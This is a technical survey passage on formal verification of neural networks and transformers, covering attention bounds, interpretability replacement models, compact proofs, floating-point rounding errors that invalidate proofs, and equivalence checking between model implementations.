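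Selecting networks by the number of proofs can also favour the less robust one. For MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, Xiao and colleagues trained a larger network with the same stability penalty. It survived the attack on 93.25% of images, compared with 92.05% for the smaller network, but the verifier proved only 59.60% robust (of the first 1,000 test images), compared with 80.68% for the smaller network. The larger network may well be the more robust of the two, since a two-minute limit on a 2018 verifier lowered its share of proofs. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, so an engineer should try a current one on the original network before giving up accuracy for easier verification.

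## Rewriting transformers into forms that people or provers can read

Language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a feedforward block then processes each position separately. Unlike the feedforward blocks, the attention heads do not resemble the networks in earlier sections, so transformers need other rewrites. These make a model easier for people to read or for a prover to handle.

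### Why the methods for ReLU networks do not carry over

For each position, an attention head computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The score for position i reading from position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Softmax turns the scores for position i into weights that add up to 1, and the head's output at position i is the weighted average of the values.

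Each score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Fixing which neurons are on therefore no longer makes the network affine, so splitting on neurons does not lead to cases that a linear program can solve exactly. Verifiers instead enclose each product between planes. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two valid upper limits are

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ −q + k + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first plane gives an upper limit of 3 and the second gives −1, but at q = −1 and k = 1 these limits are swapped. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use the earlier identity for minimums to write the smaller limit with a ReLU, so that existing methods for bounding ReLUs can find a good mixture of the two planes. On six-layer sentiment classifiers, their more precise version proved robustness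 to changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. On one of the two datasets, the average time rose from 11 to 974 seconds. The smaller limit can still be too high, because at q = k = 0 both planes give 1 and the true product is 0.

Softmax adds a second difficulty, because every weight depends on every score. Suppose a verifier has shown that the first of three weights is between 0.45 and 0.7, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. These bounds alone would allow the second weight to exceed the first. But the weights add up to 1 and the third is at least 0.2, so the first two add up to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.45, the second is at most 0.35 and is always smaller than the first. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the constraint that weights add up to 1 to prove which token a head attends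 to most.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score has its own limits. The minimum occurs with every score at one of its two limits, and sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1 combinations to check for K tokens, instead of 2ᴷ. On a classifier that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart using 16 image patches, this raised the share of images with a robustness proof from 20.3% to 77.8%. On artificial attention problems, the share with a proof fell from 18.0% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and to zero with 32 or more. It fell partly because the problems got harder, since the average margin left by an attack also shrank. But no method that uses only separate limits for each score can give a tighter bound, so proofs for longer texts require information about how the scores depend on each other.

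Text is also harder to handle than images, because its length varies and a word can't change slightly the way a pixel can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, too many to check one by one. Verifiers usually let the embeddings vary within a small box instead. In the main experiments of Zhang, Huang and colleagues, the embeddings could change by only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the box contained no text except the original.

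A proof also needs a precisely defined property. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. A proof can only show that responses pass some fixed check, such as a search for forbidden strings or the verdict of another model, and it doesn't cover harms that the check misses.

### The largest transformers with a proved property

The largest models with any formal guarantee have tens of billions of parameters, but the guarantees for them cover the fewest inputs:

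| Source | Model | What the proof establishes | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Five language models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | Limits on the probability that a response passes a check | One prompt at a time |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Which token a first-layer head attends to most | A small box around one prompt's embeddings |
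| Liu, Zhang and Zhao | Sentiment classifiers with up to six layers of width 512, and TinyBERT | The predicted label | Small changes to one word's embedding |

BEAVER runs the model on a prompt and explores the most probable continuations first. Suppose the finished responses that pass the check have a total probability of 0.70, those that fail have 0.10, and the remaining 0.20 is unexplored. The probability of passing then lies between 0.70 and 0.90, and further exploration narrows the range. BEAVER can handle a model with 70 billion parameters because it only has to run the model, not bound its outputs over a region of inputs. The result does not apply to a prompt that differs by even one word. Wadhwa and colleagues cover more prompts by sampling some and making statistical claims about the rest.

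Zhang, Huang and colleagues also report results for the whole of GPT-2 small, which they believe are the first at that size, and for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. On the medium model, their method certified 41.1% of cases, while an attack found no violation in 90.9%, and certification took about 45 minutes per sample. Their first-layer results don't rely on sampling, but their results beyond that layer depend on an error term that they estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. Because a sampled maximum can miss a larger value, these later results are weaker than proofs, although 450 tests found no counterexample.

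### Splitting attention into reading and writing

Some rewrites of attention are exact. Let xᵢ be the values at position i, written as a row, and let W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O be a head's query, key, value and output matrices. The head's score for position i reading from position j is

xᵢ(W_Q W_Kᵀ)xⱼᵀ/√d,

where d is the length of a query. If softmax turns these scores into weights aᵢⱼ, the head adds

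Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(W_V W_O)

to position i. The first product of matrices determines where the head reads, and the second determines what it writes. Grouping the matrices in this way leaves the output unchanged for every input. It doesn't make the network smaller. In GPT-2 small, where the model's width is 768 and a head's is 64, the combined writing matrix has 589,824 entries, while the two original matrices have 98,304 between them. The benefit is that a person can study reading and writing separately.

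If the weights aᵢⱼ are held fixed, the head's output is linear in the values x. But this linear version matches the original only on inputs that produce the same weights. For example, if two positions hold the numbers 0 and ln 3 (about 1.10), and a head uses these numbers as both scores and values, softmax gives weights of ¼ and ¾, so the output is about 0.82. Doubling the second number to 2.20 changes the weights to 1/10 and 9/10 and the output to 1.98. With the old weights, the output would be 1.65.

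### Anthropic's replacement model

Feedforward blocks are hard to read because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces these blocks with a more readable "cross-layer transcoder", a set of artificial neurons called features that are trained to reproduce the outputs of all the blocks. Each feature takes the model's values at one layer as input and can add to the output of the block at that layer and at every later one. The training penalises active features as well as errors, so only about a hundred of up to 10 million features are active at each token in an 18-layer test model. Many features correspond to concepts that people recognise.

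The replacement model doesn't reliably reproduce the original model. The largest version predicted the same next token as the 18-layer original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which leaves out easy cases. Errors from one layer carry over into the next, where the features also receive values unlike those in training.

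To study a particular prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the output of each feedforward block.
2. Fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the recorded values.
3. Add to each block's substitute the difference between the recorded output and the features' output.

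Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes how the correction preserves the original output of each feedforward block, so the local model matches the original exactly on that prompt and shows which features contributed to the prediction. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the main paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote their first letters.

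The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because the correction would produce it for any substitute. If f is the original block, g the substitute and p the value the block receives on the chosen prompt, the corrected block computes

g(x) + f(p) − g(p).

At x = p this equals f(p), whatever g is. Take f(x) = ReLU(x), a useless substitute g(x) = 0, and p = 2. The corrected block always outputs 2, which is right at x = 2, but at x = 5 the original outputs 5. Calculating a new correction for x = 5 requires running the original block there first. The two networks are equivalent on a region that contains a single input, so a proof about the local model on any larger region doesn't establish the same result for the original.

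Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the local model may use different mechanisms from the original. To test for this, they push the original model's values in the direction of a feature and check whether other features and the output respond as the local model predicts. The responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. These tests provide evidence only about the prompts and changes that the team tried. They also can't explain why a head attended to one position instead of another, because the local model holds the attention weights fixed.

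A substitute can match the original's behaviour but misrepresent how the original produces it. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a test on a small logical model whose true steps were known, in which the transcoder replaced multi-step computations with sums of single-step ones. A feature that can write to every later layer can skip intermediate steps, and the usual penalty on active features can reward such shortcuts. The post also gives preliminary evidence from real language models that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behaviour.

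### Making the model itself easier to read

Another approach is to train a readable model from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with most weights set to zero. For each of several simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on training text. The model relied on these circuits, since removing the few neurons in one severely impaired performance on its task.

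*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. To connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, Gao and colleagues train "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' internal values, so that mixtures of sparse and ordinary layers still predict text well. This training does not bound the difference between the models, so proofs about one don't carry over to the other.

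Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, rewrites a transformer into a form that a prover can read. He replaces softmax with sparsemax, which also produces weights that add up to 1 but is piecewise linear. For two scores s and t, the first weight is (s − t + 1)/2, limited to between 0 and 1, so scores of 0.5 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. He also uses a piecewise linear activation and removes the normalisation steps. Together, these changes raised the loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.206 in a model the size of GPT-2 small.

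Sparsemax attention still multiplies queries by keys. Somani removes this multiplication from selected heads by replacing the attention pattern with a short program that depends only on which tokens appear and where. The pattern is then constant for any one prompt, which makes the head linear. The resulting circuit for closing quotation marks has three connections. He verified on 1,280 fixed prompts that it picks the right kind of mark and keeps doing so when the values just before the output change slightly. The verification took 67 seconds in total.

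The proof applies to the rebuilt circuit, not to the original model. Other attempts in the same work show how hard it is to link the two. Retraining a small model after installing the program restored the behaviour, but the model bypassed the program. In the larger model, an exact circuit for the very similar task of matching brackets needed all 144 attention heads.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

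In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a readable description of an unmodified model to shorten a proof about it. The model takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head and no feedforward blocks or normalisation. They prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

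Since the model has only one layer, one can multiply the reading and writing matrices by the embedding and output matrices. This gives tables, with a row and a column for each number, that show how strongly the model attends to each number and what it then outputs. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

The longest proof uses none of this and consists of running the model on every input, which takes about 10¹⁸ runs for sequences of ten numbers. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. For the input 12, 30, 47, 20, it involves checking inputs made only of 47 (the largest), 20 (the last) and either 12 or 30. If the model is right on all of those, it is also right on the original input. Because each check involves at most three different numbers, the computation grows with the cube of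 the vocabulary size and the square of the sequence length.

Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs also use the observed pattern and assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. The accuracy bounds are averages over 151 models that the team trained from different random seeds:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Up to three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.31% |
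| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with one matrix simplified and crude error limits | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All these bounds are valid, and the models' true accuracy is 99.92% in every case. The shorter proofs give looser bounds because they count the model as wrong on any input where they can't show that it is right.

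The averaging step shows how understanding a model improves a bound. Suppose one part of the model contributes 0 or 10 depending on a number y, and another contributes 0 or −10 for the same y, give or take 0.1. Their sum is never below −0.1, but adding the worst cases of the two parts gives a bound of 0 − 10.1 = −10.1. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can move its average for each y into the first part. The first part then becomes 0 in both cases, and what remains of the second is at least −0.1, so the bound is exactly −0.1.

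Small errors without visible structure are the main obstacle. Their worst-case effect can be far larger than their typical effect, as with rounding errors in quantised networks. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each matrix behind the attention scores, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. Multiplying the matrices out shows that the errors mostly cancel, but makes the proof longer. The team suspects that such cancellation often has no short explanation, and suggests that researchers might in future settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases instead of proofs.

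Among the sub-cubic proofs, bounds were tighter for models that fitted the simplified description better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof and a tight bound. It also cites further work on the method by Wu and co-authors (2024) and Jaburi and co-authors (2025).

### Whether a readable replacement counts as verification

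In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) argue for proving, rather than only testing, that an edit has removed a skill from a network. They show that for any finite set of test inputs, some edited network passes every test but keeps the skill at inputs between the tests. In their example, 40,401 evenly spaced tests failed to detect the skill, but a solver found it intact in a band 0.0006 wide. They also searched trained networks with two to five inputs, 80 for each number of inputs, and found three such cases, each covering less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

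Their theorem covers tests that use only the network's outputs. Experiments on a replacement model also use the network's internals, so they might reveal the neurons responsible for the remaining skill. There is also a practical reason to accept this weaker evidence. Proofs over a region of inputs don't yet scale to current language models, and they require a property specified in advance, while a readable replacement can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

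A readable approximation of a model is useful for investigation, but it isn't verification without a bound on how far the two models can differ. It can still suggest what to prove, and an attempted proof can show where the account is fragile. In GPT-2 small, Wang and co-authors had identified two first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of a repeated name. Zhang, Huang and colleagues confirmed this behaviour on all 60 prompts tested for one head and on 36 of 60 for the other. They then let the embeddings vary slightly, so that a proof would cover more than the exact prompts tested. They could still prove the behaviour on all 60 prompts for the first head, but on only one for the second. The failed proofs may partly reflect loose bounds, so they don't show that the second head's behaviour changes.

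## When the proof is about real numbers and the program is not

Almost all the proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers, and their exact rewrites are exact only in real arithmetic. A computer usually stores each number in 32 bits and rounds the result of nearly every operation. The program therefore only approximates the network in the proof, and two equivalent networks can become programs with different outputs.

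### How rounding affects exact rewrites

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0.

If the program subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets the right answer, 1. Because the order of a sum can change its result, reordering the neurons in a layer can change the program's output.

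Folding two layers into one changes where the rounding happens. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and two layers each multiply by 1.11. For the input 1.7, the first layer gives 1.887, which rounds to 1.89, and the second gives 2.0979, which rounds to 2.10. The folded layer multiplies by 1.11² = 1.2321, which the machine stores as 1.23, so it gives 2.091, which rounds to 2.09.

The added-bias device for skip connections has a similar problem. With a bias of 5, rounding in 32 bits changes a small carried value by at most about 0.0000002. With a bias of 100,000,000, a carried value of 0.3 comes back as 0. A looser lower limit requires a larger bias, which increases the rounding error in the program.

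If a neuron's sum is always negative in exact arithmetic but can come close to zero, rounding may also switch the neuron on when the program runs. For example, 100,000,000 + 5 − 100,000,000 − 6 equals −1, so the neuron should be off. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the first addition rounds up to 100,000,008, so the result is 2 and the neuron is on. With less extreme, ordinary values, the error is millions of times smaller. A neuron that wrongly switches on outputs no more than the rounding error in its sum, so the mistake matters only if later layers magnify it or the final scores are almost tied.

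Some rewrites are exact even with rounding. Rescaling a neuron by a power of two changes only the exponents of the stored numbers, so the output stays the same to the last bit unless a value becomes too large or too small to store normally. Deleting a neuron that outputs exactly 0 in the running program also leaves the output unchanged, provided the program still adds the remaining terms in the same order.

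Rounding can also break a property of a single activation function. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.00000286.

### Networks that violate a property after a proof

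In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for inputs that refute a verifier's proofs. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on image classifiers trained for robustness. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust around it. They then used the verifier to find an input in the surrounding box with almost no margin, and kept changing its pixels by tiny random amounts until the running network gave another label.

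They tried this on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch library, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, and in 8 of the 64 that used plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor.

These results show that a proof can be false for the running program, but not how often this happens on ordinary images, because the test images were deliberately dimmed to leave no margin. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection, since they could prove robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones.

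That protection disappears if an attacker chooses the weights. Verifiers commonly merge always-on neurons into the next layer, as in the earlier section on stable neurons, and the merged weights round differently from the separate layers. Jia and Rinard built a small network in which every neuron before the last ReLU is always on, and set that ReLU's bias so that it is off by the narrowest possible margin. CROWN proved that this last neuron never switches on. When the network ran, rounding switched the neuron on for some inputs and changed the label in all five implementations.

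Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding inside the verifier instead. One neuron in their network computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is above 2⁵³, so even 64-bit arithmetic can lose the 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but MIPVerify's solver got 0. They used this neuron in a digit classifier as a switch that moves every label up by one if the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05. MIPVerify calculated that 4.38% of test images were open to attack, the same as for the original classifier, when the correct figure was 100%.

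Weights that large are easy to notice, so the team also replaced ω with a product of weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, the weights need to average only about 2.1. MIPVerify still missed the behaviour in almost every test.

A verifier with perfect arithmetic would detect this switch, but an attacker can also exploit differences between machines. Suppose one machine computes ω + 1 − ω from left to right and another cancels the two large terms first. The neuron outputs 0 on the first machine and 1 on the second, so the attacker can make the network reverse its labels on the first machine only. A verifier that computes with real numbers always gets 1, so its proof applies only to the second machine.

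The gap matters much less for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. The certifier bounds how much the margin between two classes can change per unit of distance the input moves. If that bound is 5 and the margin is 2, moving the input by up to 0.3 cannot change the label, because the margin falls by at most 1.5.

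Murray found false certificates for three normally trained 32-bit image classifiers, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the certified test images found none at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3. The same models in 16-bit arithmetic had false certificates at distances of up to about 0.009.

Murray then added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within 0.3 that the running network labelled differently. After similar changes to a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier, the search found 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. It may have missed others.

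### Allowing for the rounding error

A common suggestion is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example by verifying pixel changes of 0.1 and claiming robustness only for changes of 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that the extra margin isn't guaranteed to be large enough, because an attacker can scale the scores, and therefore the errors in them, by any factor.

If someone has proved that the rounding error in each output is at most ε, the running program is ε-equivalent to the network in the proof, and a margin above 2ε protects the label. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard error bound is roughly n × 2⁻²⁴ times the total of the products' absolute values. With 784 products whose absolute values total 50, the error is at most about 0.0023. If large terms that cancel raise that total to 10 million, the bound rises to about 470, although the true sum may be unchanged.

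Murray builds such a bound into the certifier. In simplified form, if rounding can change the margin by at most D anywhere within the chosen distance, the computed margin must exceed the old requirement by 2D, one D for the certified image and one for the nearby input. In the example above, the old requirement was 1.5, so a margin of 2 is enough for D = 0.2 (1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9) but not for D = 0.3 (1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1). The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input and lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where comparing the model with a 64-bit version before deployment recovered most of the loss. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. The theory also excludes smooth activations such as the sigmoid, whose calculation involves rounding.

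A verifier that computes bounds can use outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A three-digit machine, for example, would enclose ⅓ between 0.333 and 0.334. This covers the verifier's own rounding errors. To cover the network's errors too, the verifier has to widen the bounds by the largest rounding error that each operation in the network can make. These allowances add up, and in Murray's tests on 32-bit networks they made GPUPoly, an existing verifier of this kind, lose most of its certificates on most of the models.

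The allowances also depend on how the program computes each layer. A bound for ordinary multiplication and addition does not cover the Winograd method or a chip that computes with fewer bits. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of such verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

Computing with exact fractions would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but it is slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers exact arithmetic. The same trade-off between speed and precision affects proof checkers like the one in the earlier proposal for merged networks. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, report that the checker built into Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, while a separate checker with precise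 arithmetic is slower.

A more direct approach is to verify the program itself with a software verifier, which analyses code with its actual number formats and order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the tasks and an incorrect one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

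Integer arithmetic makes this approach easier, because the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as no value overflows. Jia and Rinard describe a version that still uses floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of one step and every weight is a multiple of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the two steps' product. Suppose that product is 0.01 and the program's error is below 0.005. A computed sum of 0.373 must then stand for 0.37, and rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. The drawback is that the network has to be quantised first, and applying the proof to the original network requires the error bounds from an earlier section. Quantised networks also need different verification methods from those in the leading tools.

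Adding small random changes to the weights gives weaker assurance. When Zombori and colleagues changed each weight by up to a billionth of its size, accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the changes upset the exact cancellation in their switch. About half the time, this turned the switch off permanently. In a case where the switch still worked, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of test images. They present this as a defence against their own attack only.

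*TAO* (2025) checks individual runs of a model instead of proving a property for all inputs. It accepts a result if each operation stays within a set tolerance, and it traces any dispute to a single operation. Different machines therefore don't have to produce identical bits, a requirement that would slow the computation and take engineering work.

### Steps between the trained model and the verified file

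Most verifiers read a network from a file in the ONNX format, so the proof is about the file. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion from the original program as largely manual and unverified. There is no standard way to get from the file back to the program, although most publications assume that the proof covers both.

The format is also ambiguous. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without a mathematical definition, and refers readers to the software libraries for details of other operations. The file does not specify the order of additions. The software that runs it may choose between several convolution algorithms, or fuse a convolution with the batch normalisation after it (the folding step from the rounding example). In the team's comparison of tools, α,β-CROWN is among those with no support for closing this gap. A counterexample from such a verifier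 may not hold for the running program either.

Errors can also enter before the network receives its input. A program may divide pixel values by their typical spread, say 0.3, before passing them to the network. A user who then verifies the network for input changes of up to 0.01 has covered changes of only 0.003 in the original pixel values.

Other inputs have no meaningful values between the allowed ones. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", checking both values separately takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs, so users commonly allow everything from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range still covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may be spurious because the property could still hold at both of those values. Vehicle, a specification language that Cordeiro and colleagues discuss, lets users state a property using the original quantities and specify the conversion,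 then generates the verifier's query from both.

### Proving that two implementations agree

Large language models often have several implementations. For example, HuggingFace Transformers provides reference versions, while vLLM provides faster ones for serving many users. Some tools can compare two such programs by applying rewrite rules to both until they match.

The tool turns each program into a computation graph, which records the operations and how results pass between them. It then puts both graphs into an e-graph, which groups equal expressions together. When a rule applies to an expression, the tool adds the new expression to the same group and keeps the old one. Repeating this until the rules add nothing new is called equality saturation.

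Suppose one program computes ReLU(2(x + y)) and the other computes ReLU(2y + 2x). The rule 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b adds 2x + 2y to the group containing 2(x + y), and the rule a + b = b + a then adds 2y + 2x. The second program also contains 2y + 2x, so its group merges with the first. ReLU gives equal results on equal inputs, so the two outputs also merge. This proves the programs equivalent.

Several tools check whether a model still computes the same function after engineers split it across many processors. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* describes Aerify, Entangle and Scalify as tools that use e-graphs and hand-written rules. One of Entangle's rules allows a matrix product to be split into parts whose results are added. For example, one processor can compute 1 × 3 and another 2 × 4, and their sum, 11, is the product of (1, 2) and (3, 4). Scalify also works out how the layout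 of the data has changed. TrainVerify checks a plan for distributed training against a description of the intended model. To handle large models, it works stage by stage and shrinks the arrays.

Hand-written rules for splitting a model don't cover all the differences between two libraries. The same 2026 paper presents Emerge, which finds missing rules as it goes:

1. Match the inputs and weights of the two programs. In GPT-2, one library stores a weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, which the tool detects by comparing the stored values.
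2. Run both programs on the same input and look for intermediate results that agree to within about 1%, sometimes after rearranging the data.
3. If no known rule explains a match, construct one from the operations that led to the two results.
4. Check the new rule, merge the two groups, and repeat.

One rule for GPT-2 equates cutting an array into pieces of width 512 with cutting it into three equal pieces. This holds only if the array is 1,536 wide, so the tool adds that condition to the rule, and a solver then proves it. The solver cannot analyse vLLM's attention operation, which combines many steps in one piece of specialised code. For rules that involve operations like this, the tool relies on tests with random inputs.

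Emerge found the two libraries' versions equivalent for models from five families. It took from 11 seconds for a 70-million-parameter GPT-2 model to 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The team has not tried it on models with around 200 billion parameters.

A failed comparison can reveal a bug, and the tool reports the earliest point where the two programs stop matching. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs, compared with 7 for TTrace, a tool that compares intermediate values with a reference run. It also found eight previously unknown problems, which the libraries' developers confirmed. When users chose certain faster attention methods for GPT-2, both libraries ignored a setting that scales the attention scores. vLLM's version of Qwen1 lacked a correction for long texts, which caused an error only when the input exceeded a certain length.

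These results do not prove that the two programs always give the same output. Of the 86 rules that Emerge used across the five models, counting repeats, a solver proved 64, and random tests found no faults in the other 22. A single wrong rule could make Emerge treat two different programs as equivalent. The comparison also covers only the operations that ran on the chosen inputs. Two of the three missed bugs were in branches that those inputs never triggered. This is a particular concern for models that send different tokens through different parts of the network.

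Even the proved rules rely on real arithmetic. The solver treats values as real numbers, so it would accept (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), although the two sides can differ when a computer rounds the results. Splitting a matrix product across processors regroups a sum in this way. Two implementations can therefore pass the comparison and still choose different tokens when the top scores are almost tied.
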